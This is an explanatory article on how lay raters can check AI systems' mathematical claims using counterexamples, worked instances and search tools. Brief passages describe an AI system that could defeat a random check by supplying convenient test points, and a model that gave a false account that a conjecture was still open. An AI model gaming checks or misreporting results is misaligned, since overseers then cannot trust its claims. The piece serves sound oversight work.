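# Generated counterexamples and worked instances for checking AI mathematical and logical claims

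## Testing a general claim with a single case

A counterexample is a single case that shows a general claim to be false. For example, the number 2 disproves the claim that all prime numbers are odd, because it is even and also prime, with only 1 and 2 as divisors. Mathematicians and logicians have long tested each other's claims this way. The method can now also help people check general mathematical and logical claims made by artificial intelligence (AI) systems. When the person judging such a claim cannot follow the proof, a program or a second AI model can look for a counterexample, and the person can check that instead.

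### More proofs than readers

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, whereas experts usually need months or years to review a major result. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), a sign error had invalidated a central argument and therefore a construction in two papers that built on it. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through thirty of the manuscripts closest to his field and thought seven were relevant.

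Careful reading takes a lot of specialists' time, as First Proof shows. In this project, mathematicians set AI systems research problems with unpublished solutions and then grade the answers. For the second round, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, tested four systems on ten problems and had 39 solutions to grade, each of at most 12 pages. They recruited 30 specialists, three for each problem, brought them together at Harvard for two days, gave each of them modest research funding and collected at least two reports on every solution. If all 30 worked both days, the grading took 60 days of specialists' time, or about a day and a half per solution. At that rate, OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would take more than a thousand days of specialists' time, if enough of the right specialists exist and are willing. They may not be willing. Lauren Williams, one of the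 organisers, called the grading "kind of a painful, thankless task" in Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, conclude from OpenAI's release that people's limited attention will not keep up with mass-produced proofs. Their essay is a polemic, and it dismisses automated proof-solving as a dead end, which is hard to reconcile with what AI systems proved in 2026. Their narrower point about attention holds whether or not the proofs are correct.

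Computers can do part of the checking. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs as code, and a small core program checks every step. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, in roughly 17 million lines of Lean. The organisation that develops the language ran the code through its checker, which no human reader could have matched, and vouched for the proof a day later, according to the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. But much of what AI systems produce comes without such code. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of OpenAI's main results had it. Someone also still has to check that the code matches the accompanying text. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s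 approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found a mismatch between the written paper and the Lean proof published with OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. Hansen believes that the code does contain a solution.

Researchers now routinely use a second language model to grade proofs written in ordinary prose. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) treats this as the standard tool but notes its well-documented biases. *ProofCouncil* (2026), which describes a system that pairs a proof-writing model with a critic, reports that the critic works from the same interpretation of the problem as the proof-writing model, so it is unlikely to catch a misreading. Even if the grader is accurate, a person who cannot follow the proof also has to take the grader's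 verdict on trust.

That person is often a *lay rater*, someone without mathematical training whom a developer or researcher asks to judge an AI system's claim. Developers train and evaluate language models partly on people's judgements of their answers. There are far too few specialists to judge every mathematical answer, but lay raters are plentiful. Most people who ask a chatbot a mathematical question are in the same position as lay raters, so whatever helps lay raters may help them too.

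A lay rater cannot judge a proof by its appearance. The mathematician Terence Tao said in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that bad mathematicians used to give themselves away by writing badly and stressing the wrong things, but "AI has broken that signal." The First Proof referees repeatedly found solutions that worked through the routine parts in meticulous detail but rushed the hardest steps, sometimes merely citing "standard arguments". *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that a single wrong assertion in the middle of a proof can make the whole proof unsound without any visible sign, even if every later step is locally valid.

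Yet the same rater can multiply two numbers, or look at a small situation and see what is true in it. For example, a model might output the claim that this argument is valid: every nurse on the ward has had the vaccine; Ana has had the vaccine; therefore Ana is a nurse on the ward. If the ward has one vaccinated nurse and one vaccinated cook, and Ana is the cook, both premises are true and the conclusion is false. The argument is therefore invalid, and the rater can see this without having studied logic.

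### The parts of a general claim

A claim that Buchbinder and Zazkis (2024), in *On Convincing Power of Counterexamples*, put to mathematics teachers will serve to fix the vocabulary:

> n² + n + 17 is prime for every whole number n.

"For every whole number n, n² + n + 17 is prime" is a *universal claim*, a claim that everything meeting certain *hypotheses* also has a certain property, the *conclusion*. Its only hypothesis is that n is a whole number, and its conclusion is that n² + n + 17 is prime. The whole numbers here are 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a prime is a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself.

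An *instance* is one concrete object or situation that the claim covers, such as n = 3. Substituting 3 gives 9 + 3 + 17 = 29, which is prime, so n = 3 is a *confirming instance*, one that satisfies both the hypothesis and the conclusion. A *counterexample* is an instance that satisfies every hypothesis but not the conclusion.

The claim that n² + n + 17 is prime for every integer n ≥ 0 is false, because at n = 16 the value is 256 + 16 + 17 = 289, which is 17 × 17. The sixteen values from n = 0 to n = 15 are all prime: 17, 19, 23, 29, 37, 47, 59, 73, 89, 107, 127, 149, 173, 199, 227 and 257.

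A counterexample must be a case that the claim covers and for which the claim is false. At n = ½ the expression equals 17¾, which is not prime, but the claim covers only whole numbers. A *misapplied counterexample* is an instance that someone offers as a refutation but that does not refute the claim as stated.

### Why one case can refute and no number of cases can prove

Write H(x) for "x meets the hypotheses" and C(x) for "the conclusion holds for x". A universal claim then has the form

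> for every x, if H(x), then C(x),

and to deny it is to assert

> there is at least one x with H(x) and not C(x).

A counterexample is such an x, so giving one proves the denial, however many other instances satisfy the claim. The failure at n = 16 refutes the claim despite the sixteen successes before it.

A confirming case cannot prove a general claim the way a counterexample can disprove one. It shows only that the claim holds in that case, and if the claim covers infinitely many cases, infinitely many remain untested no matter how many are tried. Someone who stops at n = 15 has a list of successes that looks just like the list for a true claim. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* explains what a proof is for with the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. Trying 2 + 4 and 6 + 10 illustrates the pattern, but establishing it requires an argument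 that covers all the cases at once. An even number is twice some whole number, so the sum of two even numbers is 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), which is also twice a whole number.

A longer run of successes doesn't prove a general claim either. With 41 in place of 17, the formula becomes n² + n + 41, which is prime for every n from 0 to 39 but not for n = 40, where it equals 1,681, or 41 × 41. In research mathematics, too, one counterexample can settle a question that many confirmed cases leave open. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* reports that a single short formula refuted the Jacobian conjecture, about when polynomial formulas can be reversed, above two dimensions in 2026, and that the two-dimensional case remains open even though computers have confirmed it for polynomials up to degree 100.

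The exception is a universal claim that covers only finitely many cases, because we can check every one. For example, the sixteen calculations above prove that n² + n + 17 is prime for every whole number n from 0 to 15.

### Cases that refute and cases that explain

A generated case can show a lay rater that the claim is false, as n = 16 does, or help them understand what it means. Someone who has not used algebra since school may not clearly understand what a model has claimed about n² + n + 17 until they work out the value for n = 3.

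A well-chosen instance sometimes also shows the reader why a claim is true. For example, 6 is three pairs and 10 is five pairs, so together they make eight pairs with nothing left over, and the reader can see that any other numbers of pairs would work too. Buchbinder and Zazkis trace the phrase for this, seeing "a general in the particular", to the mathematics educators John Mason and David Pimm. But an instance that merely illustrates a claim is easy to mistake for evidence. The sum 6 + 10 = 16 illustrates a true claim and n = 3 illustrates a false one, but the rater can't tell which is which from the calculations alone.

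Counterexamples also differ in how much they explain. Alongside n = 16, Buchbinder and Zazkis consider a family of counterexamples, n = 17k, where k is any positive whole number. Substituting gives (17k)² + 17k + 17 = 17(17k² + k + 1), which is a multiple of 17 larger than 17 and so never prime. (The factorisation in their article omits the middle k, but the conclusion still holds.) They regard 17k as more transparent because it shows why the claim fails and gives infinitely many counterexamples, while 16 requires a computation and does not suggest that others exist.

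The counterexample n = 16 can also show why n² + n + 17 is not always prime. Since n² + n = n × (n + 1), the value at n = 16 is 16 × 17 + 17, which equals 17 × 17. Similarly, for any whole number c greater than 1, n² + n + c is not prime at n = c − 1, where it equals c × c. The layout of the arithmetic therefore affects whether a reader can see why the claim fails. This matters when a program generates the counterexample, because it could just as well generate the layout.

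### Finding a counterexample and recognising one

Whether any of this helps a lay rater depends first on how often a counterexample can be found. Every false universal claim has one, but it may be enormous or lie where nobody thinks to look. Recent searches have found many. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), the mathematician Tim Gehrunger describes a study in which he and his colleagues had the language model GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from 656 mathematics papers posted between January 2025 and July 2026 and search for explicit counterexamples to them. The model reported major errors in about 6% of the papers. The cryptographer D. J. Bernstein, who keeps a list of errors in published proofs, records that in October 2026 the company Axiom Math produced counterexamples to more than 30 published claims in the classification of finite simple groups. Neither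 figure shows how many false claims the searches missed, which a rater who receives no counterexample needs to know.

A lay rater may also be unable to tell whether a counterexample is genuine. Checking n = 16 takes one multiplication, but the arithmetic for n = ½ is just as correct, and a rater who looks only at the arithmetic will accept both. In the study of real papers that Gehrunger describes, a further 28% fell into a category for counterexamples that exploit a gap in the literal wording of a theorem whose intent is clear. Deciding whether such a theorem is false takes some judgement. Earlier research that Buchbinder and Zazkis cite found that people also tend to treat a genuine counterexample as an exception and go on believing the rule. A rater who dismisses genuine counterexamples gains nothing from seeing them, and one who accepts misapplied ones will mark true claims as false,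 and will do so more often when the program supplies more cases.

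## What a counterexample has to show, and how much of it a lay rater can check

Most mathematical claims have several hypotheses. Written out separately, they give a universal claim the form

> for every x, if H₁(x), H₂(x), … and Hₖ(x), then C(x).

An instance that doesn't satisfy all of a claim's hypotheses can't refute the claim, even if the conclusion is false for that instance. For example, every whole number divisible by both 4 and 6 is also divisible by 12. The number 18 is divisible by 6 but not by 12, and it isn't a counterexample because it is not divisible by 4. The number 12 is a counterexample to the stronger claim that every whole number divisible by both 4 and 6 is divisible by 24.

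### A checklist

A rater has four things to check in a supposed counterexample, and each failed check indicates a different kind of misapplied counterexample.

| What to check | Misapplication if the check fails | True claim | Case offered against it | Why the claim survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The instance is of the right kind | Out-of-range instance | The square of a whole number is never smaller than the number. | ½, whose square is ¼ | ½ is not a whole number. |
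| Every hypothesis holds | Unmet hypothesis | The sum of two primes greater than 2 is even. | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 is not greater than 2. |
| The conclusion fails | False failure | The digits of a multiple of 9 add up to a multiple of 9. | 99, whose digits add up to 18 and not 9 | 18 is a multiple of 9. |
| The claim tested is the claim made | Substituted claim | Every whole number that ends in 0 is divisible by 5. | 15, which is divisible by 5 but ends in 5 | 15 refutes only the converse, that every number divisible by 5 ends in 0. |

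The first check is technically part of the second, since "x is a whole number" is itself a hypothesis. It is listed separately because writers often leave it unstated. A claim about "every n" may depend on a definition of n from a page earlier, and a program searching for counterexamples may not have received that page.

The fourth check guards against mistranslation. A program usually cannot test a model's sentence directly, so a person or another model first has to turn it into code, and may drop a condition. An instance may then pass the first three checks against the code without refuting the original claim. Google DeepMind's *Formal Conjectures*, a collection of conjectures written in Lean, warns that a formal statement can miss nuances of the original. Its maintainers rely on careful human review and plan to run AlphaProof, an AI system that proves theorems in Lean, to help find mistranslations.

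Sometimes a counterexample refutes a claim as written because the write-up misstates the underlying theory. In *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, Buzzard (2026) describes asking two language models to write an exposition of an established theory. He gave it to a company whose tool translates mathematics into Lean, and the company sent back an explicit counterexample to one of the claims. The exposition had described a standard construction wrongly, so the counterexample refuted the exposition and not the theory. It was still useful, because Buzzard had missed the mistake when he read the document.

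The checks also vary widely in difficulty. Showing that 289 is not prime takes only one multiplication, because one factorisation is enough. Now suppose the claim is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and a model offers 28 as a counterexample because 28 = 13 + 15 and 15 is not prime. 28 is a counterexample only if every way of splitting it fails, and 5 + 23 works. A check becomes hard when a hypothesis requires something to hold everywhere, or when the conclusion asserts that something exists, because the rater then has to establish a second universal claim to refute the first. The Jacobian conjecture has both features.

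### The Jacobian counterexample, half by arithmetic

The conjecture concerns polynomial maps. A polynomial is an expression that combines variables and numbers by addition, subtraction and multiplication, such as 2x − 3x²y. A polynomial map in three variables takes three numbers and returns three numbers, each given by a polynomial. We can think of it as moving points in space.

At each point such a map has a *Jacobian determinant*, a number that measures how much the map magnifies volumes nearby, with a minus sign if it also mirrors shapes. If the determinant is zero, the map flattens space at that point. Otherwise, the map can be undone near that point. According to the conjecture, if a polynomial map's determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the whole map, returning every point to where it started.

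In one variable, the determinant is the slope. The map that sends x to 2x + 3 has slope 2 everywhere, and subtracting 3 and then halving undoes it.

Anyone can write down a polynomial map that moves two points to the same place, and anyone can write down one with a constant determinant. As SciTechDaily explains, the difficulty lies in finding one map with both properties. The map that Levent Alpöge found with the model Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 sends (x, y, z) to these three outputs:

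- first output: (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- second output: y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- third output: 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Start with the point (0, 0, −1/4). Here xy = 0, so 1 + xy = 1 and 4 + 3xy = 4.

- first output: 1³ × (−1/4) + 0² × 1 × 4 = −1/4
- second output: 0 + 3 × 0 × 1² × (−1/4) + 3 × 0 × 0² × 4 = 0
- third output: 2 × 0 − 3 × 0² × 0 − 0³ × (−1/4) = 0

At the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), we have xy = −3/2 and y² = 9/4, so 1 + xy = −1/2 and 4 + 3xy = 4 − 9/2 = −1/2.

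- first output: (−1/8) × 13/2 + 9/4 × (−1/2) × (−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- second output: −3/2 + 3 × 1/4 × 13/2 + 3 × 9/4 × (−1/2) = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- third output: 2 − 3 × (−3/2) − 13/2 = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

Both points go to (−1/4, 0, 0), and so does a third, (−1, 3/2, 13/2). A map that undid this one would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to all three points, which no map can do. So the conclusion of the conjecture fails, and checking this took only arithmetic with fractions.

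The conclusion is that an inverse exists, so a counterexample has to rule out every candidate inverse. Nobody could check the candidates one by one, but two points with the same image rule them all out at once, which is why a lay rater can do this half of the check.

A rater who does the arithmetic also doesn't have to take anyone's word for the result. A couple of days after the discovery, Cook asked Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before someone found a counterexample (*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, 2026). Claude replied that nobody had found one and that the problem was still open. A rater who relied on that answer instead of doing the fractions would have rejected a genuine counterexample.

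### The other half is a universal claim

A rater who has worked through the fractions still doesn't know whether the map meets the hypothesis, which requires the determinant to be the same non-zero number at every point of space. The rater can't check each point individually because there are infinitely many.

To compute the determinant at a point, we first write down nine slopes in three rows. Each row belongs to one output and lists how fast that output changes when x, y or z increases and the other two stay fixed. If the rows are (a, b, c), (d, e, f) and (g, h, i), the determinant is

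> a(ei − fh) − b(di − fg) + c(dh − eg).

The calculation is short at points of the form (0, 0, z). When x and y are both tiny, products such as xy and y² are negligible, and the map is nearly the same as sending (x, y, z) to (z, y + 3xz, 2x). The rows of slopes at (0, 0, z) are therefore (0, 0, 1), (3z, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 0), which agree with the full table of slopes in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026). The first two terms of the determinant are zero and the third is 1 × (3z × 0 − 1 × 2), so the determinant is −2 for every z.

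That settles infinitely many points at once, but it proves very little, because the polynomial x − 2 also equals −2 at every point (0, 0, z) and is not constant. A less convenient point, such as (1, −3/2, 13/2), is a better test. The rows there are (−9/16, −3/8, −1/8), (3/8, 25/4, 3/4) and (−17/2, −3, −1), and the three terms of the determinant are 9/4, 9/4 and −13/2, which again add up to −2.

It is surprising that everything except the constant term cancels. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, points out how much has to cancel. The outputs have degree at most 7, so no term multiplies more than seven variables together, counting repeats. Taking a slope lowers the degree by one, and the determinant multiplies slopes in threes, so its degree could be as high as 3 × 6 = 18. A polynomial of degree 18 in three variables has up to 1,329 coefficients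 besides its constant term (Tao's post gives 1,299), and all of them have to be zero.

### Checking the determinant at random points

A rater can test whether the determinant is −2 everywhere without following that cancellation, by computing it at random points. If it is not −2 everywhere, the determinant plus 2 is a polynomial of degree at most 18 that is not identically zero. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma limits how often such a polynomial can be zero. If each coordinate of a point is drawn independently from N different numbers, all equally likely, then a polynomial of degree at most d that is not identically zero equals zero at that point with probability at most d/N.

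A polynomial of degree d in one variable has at most d roots, so at most d of the N numbers can be roots. A polynomial in two variables can be arranged by powers of y. The highest power, yᵏ, is multiplied by a polynomial in x of degree at most d − k, which is zero at a random x with probability at most (d − k)/N. If it isn't zero, substituting x leaves a polynomial in y with at most k roots, and a random y is one of them with probability at most k/N. The probability that the whole polynomial is zero is therefore at most the sum of these bounds, d/N. The same argument extends the result to a third variable.

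Here d is 18. If each coordinate is a random whole number from 1 to 1,000,000, a map with the wrong determinant passes the test at one point with probability at most 18 in a million. The limit for passing at both of two independently drawn points is about 3 in ten billion. Smaller numbers are easier to work with on a pocket calculator. With coordinates from 1 to 100, the limit for a single point rises to 18%, but three independent points bring it below 0.6%.

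The bound applies only if the rater, or a random number generator that the model does not control, picks the test points. If the system that proposed the map supplies them, every point could lie on a line like (0, 0, z), where a wrong determinant happens to look right. The arithmetic must also be exact, since rounding can hide a small difference or create one.

For this polynomial, checking enough points would be a proof. With N = 19 the limit is 18/19, which is below 1, so a polynomial of degree at most 18 that is not identically zero must be non-zero somewhere on a grid of 19 × 19 × 19 points. If the determinant equals −2 at all 6,859 points, it equals −2 everywhere. No rater would do this by hand, but a computer can do it almost instantly.

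A computer can also multiply everything out and check that the terms cancel. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives short Mathematica code that verifies the example. Ramos and colleagues proved the same thing in Isabelle, a proof assistant comparable to Lean. Their code derives the slopes from the rules for polynomials rather than importing them from another program. A lay rater who has never studied calculus has to take the nine slope formulas from some such source, so even the random test relies partly on software.

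Specialists had a much harder time with proofs of the conjecture. SciTechDaily reports that Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, both famous in the field, produced arguments with subtle errors. In 2004, after spending about a hundred hours checking every detail of a colleague's proof of the two-variable case, a mathematician announced that it was correct. The proof had a flaw, according to a discussion on Wikipedia's *Talk:Jacobian conjecture*.

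The fourth item on the checklist still applies to the map. The map refutes the conjecture in three or more variables, because we can add coordinates that it leaves unchanged, and Ramos and colleagues prove that adding them does not change the determinant. It has no bearing on the two-variable conjecture, so a model that cited it to refute that case would be offering an out-of-range instance.

### Pinchuk's map, which looks just as good

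In 1994 the mathematician Sergey Pinchuk published a polynomial map that passes the arithmetical half of the test and yet does not refute the Jacobian conjecture. It takes two real numbers, x and y, to two real numbers, p and q, by way of some intermediate expressions:

- t = xy − 1
- h = t(xt + 1)
- f = (xt + 1)²(t² + y)
- p = f + h
- q = −t² − 6th(h + 1) − u, where u = 170fh + 91h² + 195fh² + 69h³ + 75fh³ + (75/4)h⁴

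Every term in the formula for u contains h, so u is zero whenever h is. At (1, 0), t = −1 and xt + 1 = 0, which makes h and f zero, so p = 0 and q = −1. At (−1, −2), t = 1 and xt + 1 = 0, so again p = 0 and q = −1. The two points have the same image, so the map has no inverse.

Its determinant is t² + (t + f(13 + 15h))² + f². A sum of squares is never negative, and this one could be zero only if t and f were both zero. But when t = 0, we have xy = 1 and f = y, and y can't be zero if xy = 1. So the determinant is positive everywhere.

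The Jacobian determinant of Pinchuk's map is never zero, but it is not constant, since it equals 11 at (0, 0) and 170 at (1, 1). The map therefore refutes the strong real Jacobian conjecture, the claim that any real polynomial map whose determinant is never zero is one-to-one. It does not refute the original conjecture, which requires a constant determinant. If it did, it would have settled the two-variable case in 1994, but that case is still open.

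The mistake is easy to make because the two hypotheses are often equivalent. As Tao notes, a polynomial over the complex numbers that is never zero must be constant, so a mathematician working over them can use either wording. The hypotheses are not equivalent over the real numbers, because x² + 1 is never zero but is not constant.

A rater who checked only that a map sends two points to the same place would accept Pinchuk's map as readily as Alpöge's. Two unequal values of the determinant are enough to rule out Pinchuk's map, or any other whose determinant isn't constant, and a program could easily print a few values next to every proposed map. Confirming that a determinant is constant takes many points or a proof.

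### Counterexamples that nobody can check by substitution

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed in the plane. The corners of a unit square give four such pairs, but four points can give five if they form two equilateral triangles with sides of length one and a shared side. Erdős believed that the largest possible count grows only slightly faster than n. More precisely, for every positive number ε, however small, the count should stay below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

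No single arrangement of points can refute the unit distance conjecture, because it allows exceptions until n, the number of points, is "large enough". A rater could verify every distance in a drawing of a million points and still not learn whether the conjecture is true. The counterexample has to be an endless sequence of ever larger arrangements that all have more than n^(1+ε) unit distances, for one fixed ε > 0. Alon, Bloom and colleagues, in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, give a simplified version of the argument in which ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. With an exponent that small, n^(1+ε) does not reach even 2n until n has nearly 5 × 10³⁶ digits, which is too many to write out, and nobody could draw that many points.

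The points come from number systems that generalise the whole numbers. Erdős had used a square grid, which corresponds to one such system. OpenAI's model used an infinite sequence of increasingly complicated systems and relied on a deep theorem from the 1960s to show that a suitable sequence exists. Many mathematicians can't check this argument either. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who co-wrote the *Remarks* with eight others, writes that he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess it in detail. Daniel Litt, who knows the relevant area, convinced himself fairly quickly that it was correct. Victor Wang adds that checking went smoothly because the final argument fills only a few pages, and that people might have been less willing to work through a longer one.

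The invariant subspace problem resists substitution for another reason, which is that the counterexample is a single object. The claim concerns *operators* on a Hilbert space, which extends ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions. The standard example consists of infinite lists of numbers whose squares add up to a finite total. An operator turns each list into another list in a way that respects addition and scaling and never enlarges a list by more than some fixed factor. A *subspace* is a part of the space where adding or scaling lists always gives a list in the same part. It is *invariant* if applying the operator also gives a list in that part, and *closed* if it includes the limits of its own sequences. The claim was that every operator has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero list alone and the whole space.

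On December 2, 2026, Anthropic published a five-page paper signed by Claude that refutes this claim with an operator that has no such subspace. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), the operator is the limit of a sequence of operators on larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces, so a rater could not substitute numbers into it as into Alpöge's map. Even with a convenient formula, a rater would have to rule out every subspace, because the claim is that one exists. Finding that the operator leads out of one subspace would rule out only that subspace, just as finding that 13 + 15 is the wrong way to split 28 rules out only that split. In the Jacobian example, two points that the map sends to the same place ruled out all the candidates at once. Claude's paper needs a proof, which assumes that an invariant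 subspace exists and derives a contradiction.

Nearby results could easily pass for refutations of the same claim:

- In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read published operators without closed invariant subspaces on Banach spaces, a broader class that includes spaces with no notion of angle. These left the question about Hilbert spaces open, as Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) explains. Against the Hilbert-space claim they were out-of-range instances.
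- An OpenAI result from autumn 2026 concerned *hyperinvariant* subspaces, which have to stay invariant under many other operators as well. An operator with no hyperinvariant subspace may still have an invariant one, so citing that result would risk a false failure.
- If a translation of the claim loses the word "closed", the claim becomes true. Start from any non-zero list, apply the operator again and again, and take all finite combinations of the results. They form an invariant subspace, and in infinitely many dimensions it is never the whole space. Claude's operator has subspaces of this kind like any other.
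- If a translation loses the condition on dimension, the claim becomes false for a silly reason. A one-dimensional space has no subspaces besides zero and itself. Google DeepMind's *Invariant Subspace Problem*, the Lean version in its collection, therefore requires at least two dimensions.

For results like these, a person who can't follow the proof depends on a formal check, and these checks vary widely in length. Buzzard reports that the first complete Lean proof of the unit-distance result ran to 1.2 million lines. Lean's mathematical library, which took nine years to write, has 2.3 million. The proof was so long largely because it also had to prove the deep number theory that the construction uses. Boris Alexeev of OpenAI produced it by steering a model through three weeks of work. Go Check Yourself reports 3,753 lines for the invariant-subspace proof.

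In July 2026 a colleague sent Buzzard a 12-page document by an AI system, giving a counterexample to a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's about group schemes, which generalise the groups of ordinary algebra. Buzzard declined to read it and asked for a Lean version instead. Four hours later he had a file of 1,076 lines, less than a thousandth of the length of the unit-distance proof.

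Buzzard accepted that file in under five minutes without reading the proof. He first looked through the code for anything harmful, since a malicious Lean file could delete his data. Then he confirmed that the theorem used only concepts already defined in Lean's library, that it stated the existence of a counterexample, and that Lean accepted the proof. A lay rater could do the last check on a machine that somebody else has made safe, but the two before it require knowing what a group scheme is.

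For the invariant-subspace proof, too, no machine checks whether the Lean statement matches the one in the paper. Anthropic acknowledges this in its own files, according to Matemáticas y sus fronteras. Go Check Yourself ran the proof through three independent checking programs, and all three accepted it. Its auditors still had to trace each term in the statement back to its definition to confirm that the theorem concerned closed subspaces of a Hilbert space.

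## How programs and language models search for counterexamples

A person or program has to find a case before a rater can check it. A program can easily find a counterexample to the claim that n² + n + 17 is always prime. It counts up from n = 0, tests whether each value is prime, and stops at n = 16, where the value is not prime. The program needs each hypothesis and the conclusion in a form it can test. If time runs out before it finds a counterexample, it can report only the range it covered.

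### Trying small cases and random cases

The first counterexample found by counting up, if there is one, is the smallest, which helps a rater who has to check it by hand. But the method slows down badly when an instance has many parts. There are ten billion lists of ten digits, and every extra digit multiplies that number by ten. According to Isabelle's *Examples for the 'quickcheck' command*, exhaustive testing is complete but grows exponentially with depth, whereas random testing is incomplete but explores faster.

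*QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) introduced a tool for checking computer programs that did much to popularize random testing. The user writes down a property that should always hold, and the tool tries it on 100 random inputs, starting with small ones and gradually allowing larger ones. For example, a user might believe that joining two lists and reversing the result is the same as reversing each list and then joining them in the original order. QuickCheck returns the counterexample [2] and [−2, 1]. Joining these lists and then reversing the result gives [1, −2, 2], while reversing each list before joining them gives [2, 1, −2].

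Lean has a similar command called `plausible`. Given the claim that two arrays of the same size are equal, it returns the counterexample [0] and [1]. In the example in Lean's *Plausible*, the command also prints "1 = 1" for the two sizes and a line reporting that [0] = [1] does not hold. A rater can use these lines to check the hypothesis and the conclusion separately.

Random testing works poorly when few instances meet the hypotheses. QuickCheck discards any input that fails them and by default gives up after 1,000 candidates, so it may stop after only 64 valid tests. Even 100 valid tests can be weak evidence. Claessen and Hughes tested a procedure that inserts a number into a sorted list and should leave the list sorted. In one run, 49 of the 100 valid lists were empty and 32 had a single element. A procedure that worked only on lists this short would have passed 81 of the tests. Short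 lists dominate because every list with at most one element is sorted, but only half of random two-element lists are, and longer lists are sorted even less often.

The remedy is to generate sorted lists directly, but then someone has to write a generator for each kind of object. For the Jacobian conjecture, a random tester would discard practically every map it generated, because a random polynomial map almost never has a constant Jacobian determinant. The computer also has to decide whether the conclusion holds for a given instance. If the conclusion is that two infinite lists are equal, it cannot confirm this by comparing them element by element, because the comparison never ends when they are equal.

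### Solving for a counterexample

A constraint solver works backwards from the conditions that a counterexample must satisfy. To test the claim that every x satisfying H(x) also satisfies C(x), it looks for an x that satisfies H(x) but not C(x). Suppose the claim is that 3x + 7 never equals 1,000,000 when x is a whole number. A whole number picked at random from 1 to a million has a one-in-a-million chance of refuting the claim, but a solver can rearrange the equation and return x = 333,331.

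Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine logic with arithmetic and other theories. An SMT solver returns a solution, reports that none exists, or stops without an answer. If no solution exists, the claim is true, provided that the formula given to the solver correctly expresses the claim's negation. The last outcome is unavoidable for some claims, because no algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a whole-number solution.

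A finite model finder also searches for counterexamples, but to claims about abstract structures. One such claim is that every associative operation is commutative. An operation ∘ combines two things into one. It is associative if (a ∘ b) ∘ c always equals a ∘ (b ∘ c), and commutative if a ∘ b always equals b ∘ a. A model finder such as Mace4 looks for a counterexample among operations on two elements, then on three, and so on. It can stop at two, because the operation that always returns the first of its two inputs is a counterexample. A lay rater can check that this operation is associative, since both ways of grouping a, b and c give a, and that it is not commutative, since a ∘ b is a but b ∘ a is b.

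The search quickly gets harder as the structures grow. There are 16 possible binary operations on two elements, 19,683 on three, about 4.3 billion on four and about 3 × 10¹⁷ on five. Model finders can search larger structures than checking candidates one by one would allow, because they rule out many at once, for instance by skipping structures that differ from earlier ones only in the names of their elements.

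Nitpick, a model finder for Isabelle, searches for counterexamples one size of structure at a time. For each size, it translates the negation of the claim into a formula whose variables are true or false and passes it to a solver. This works for finite structures, but there are infinitely many whole numbers, so the search can use only a limited range of them. If a program used only the numbers 0 to 4, it might report 4 as a counterexample to the claim that every whole number has a larger one. Nitpick avoids this by treating numbers outside the range as undefined (Blanchette and Nipkow, *Nitpick*, 2009). When a result depends on an undefined value, Nitpick labels it a potential counterexample and keeps searching. Refute, an older tool, lacked this safeguard, so any counterexample it gave to a claim about an infinite type could be spurious.

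The published comparison is now mainly of historical interest. Blanchette (2010), in *Nitpick*, tested each tool for ten seconds per statement on 2,400 randomly altered theorems from 12 parts of Isabelle's library. Nitpick found counterexamples to 1,243, Refute to 543 and Quickcheck, Isabelle's random tester, to 368. These numbers do not give exact success rates, because altering a theorem does not always make it false. The best tool varied with the subject. Quickcheck found no counterexamples among the 200 topology statements, where Nitpick found 139, but it found 43 in a calculus set where Nitpick found 26.

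Blanchette also ran Nitpick on a standard collection of problems for theorem provers, and it produced counterexamples to five formulas that two other programs had supposedly proved. These counterexamples exposed three bugs in those programs, and one of those bugs exposed a bug in Nitpick.

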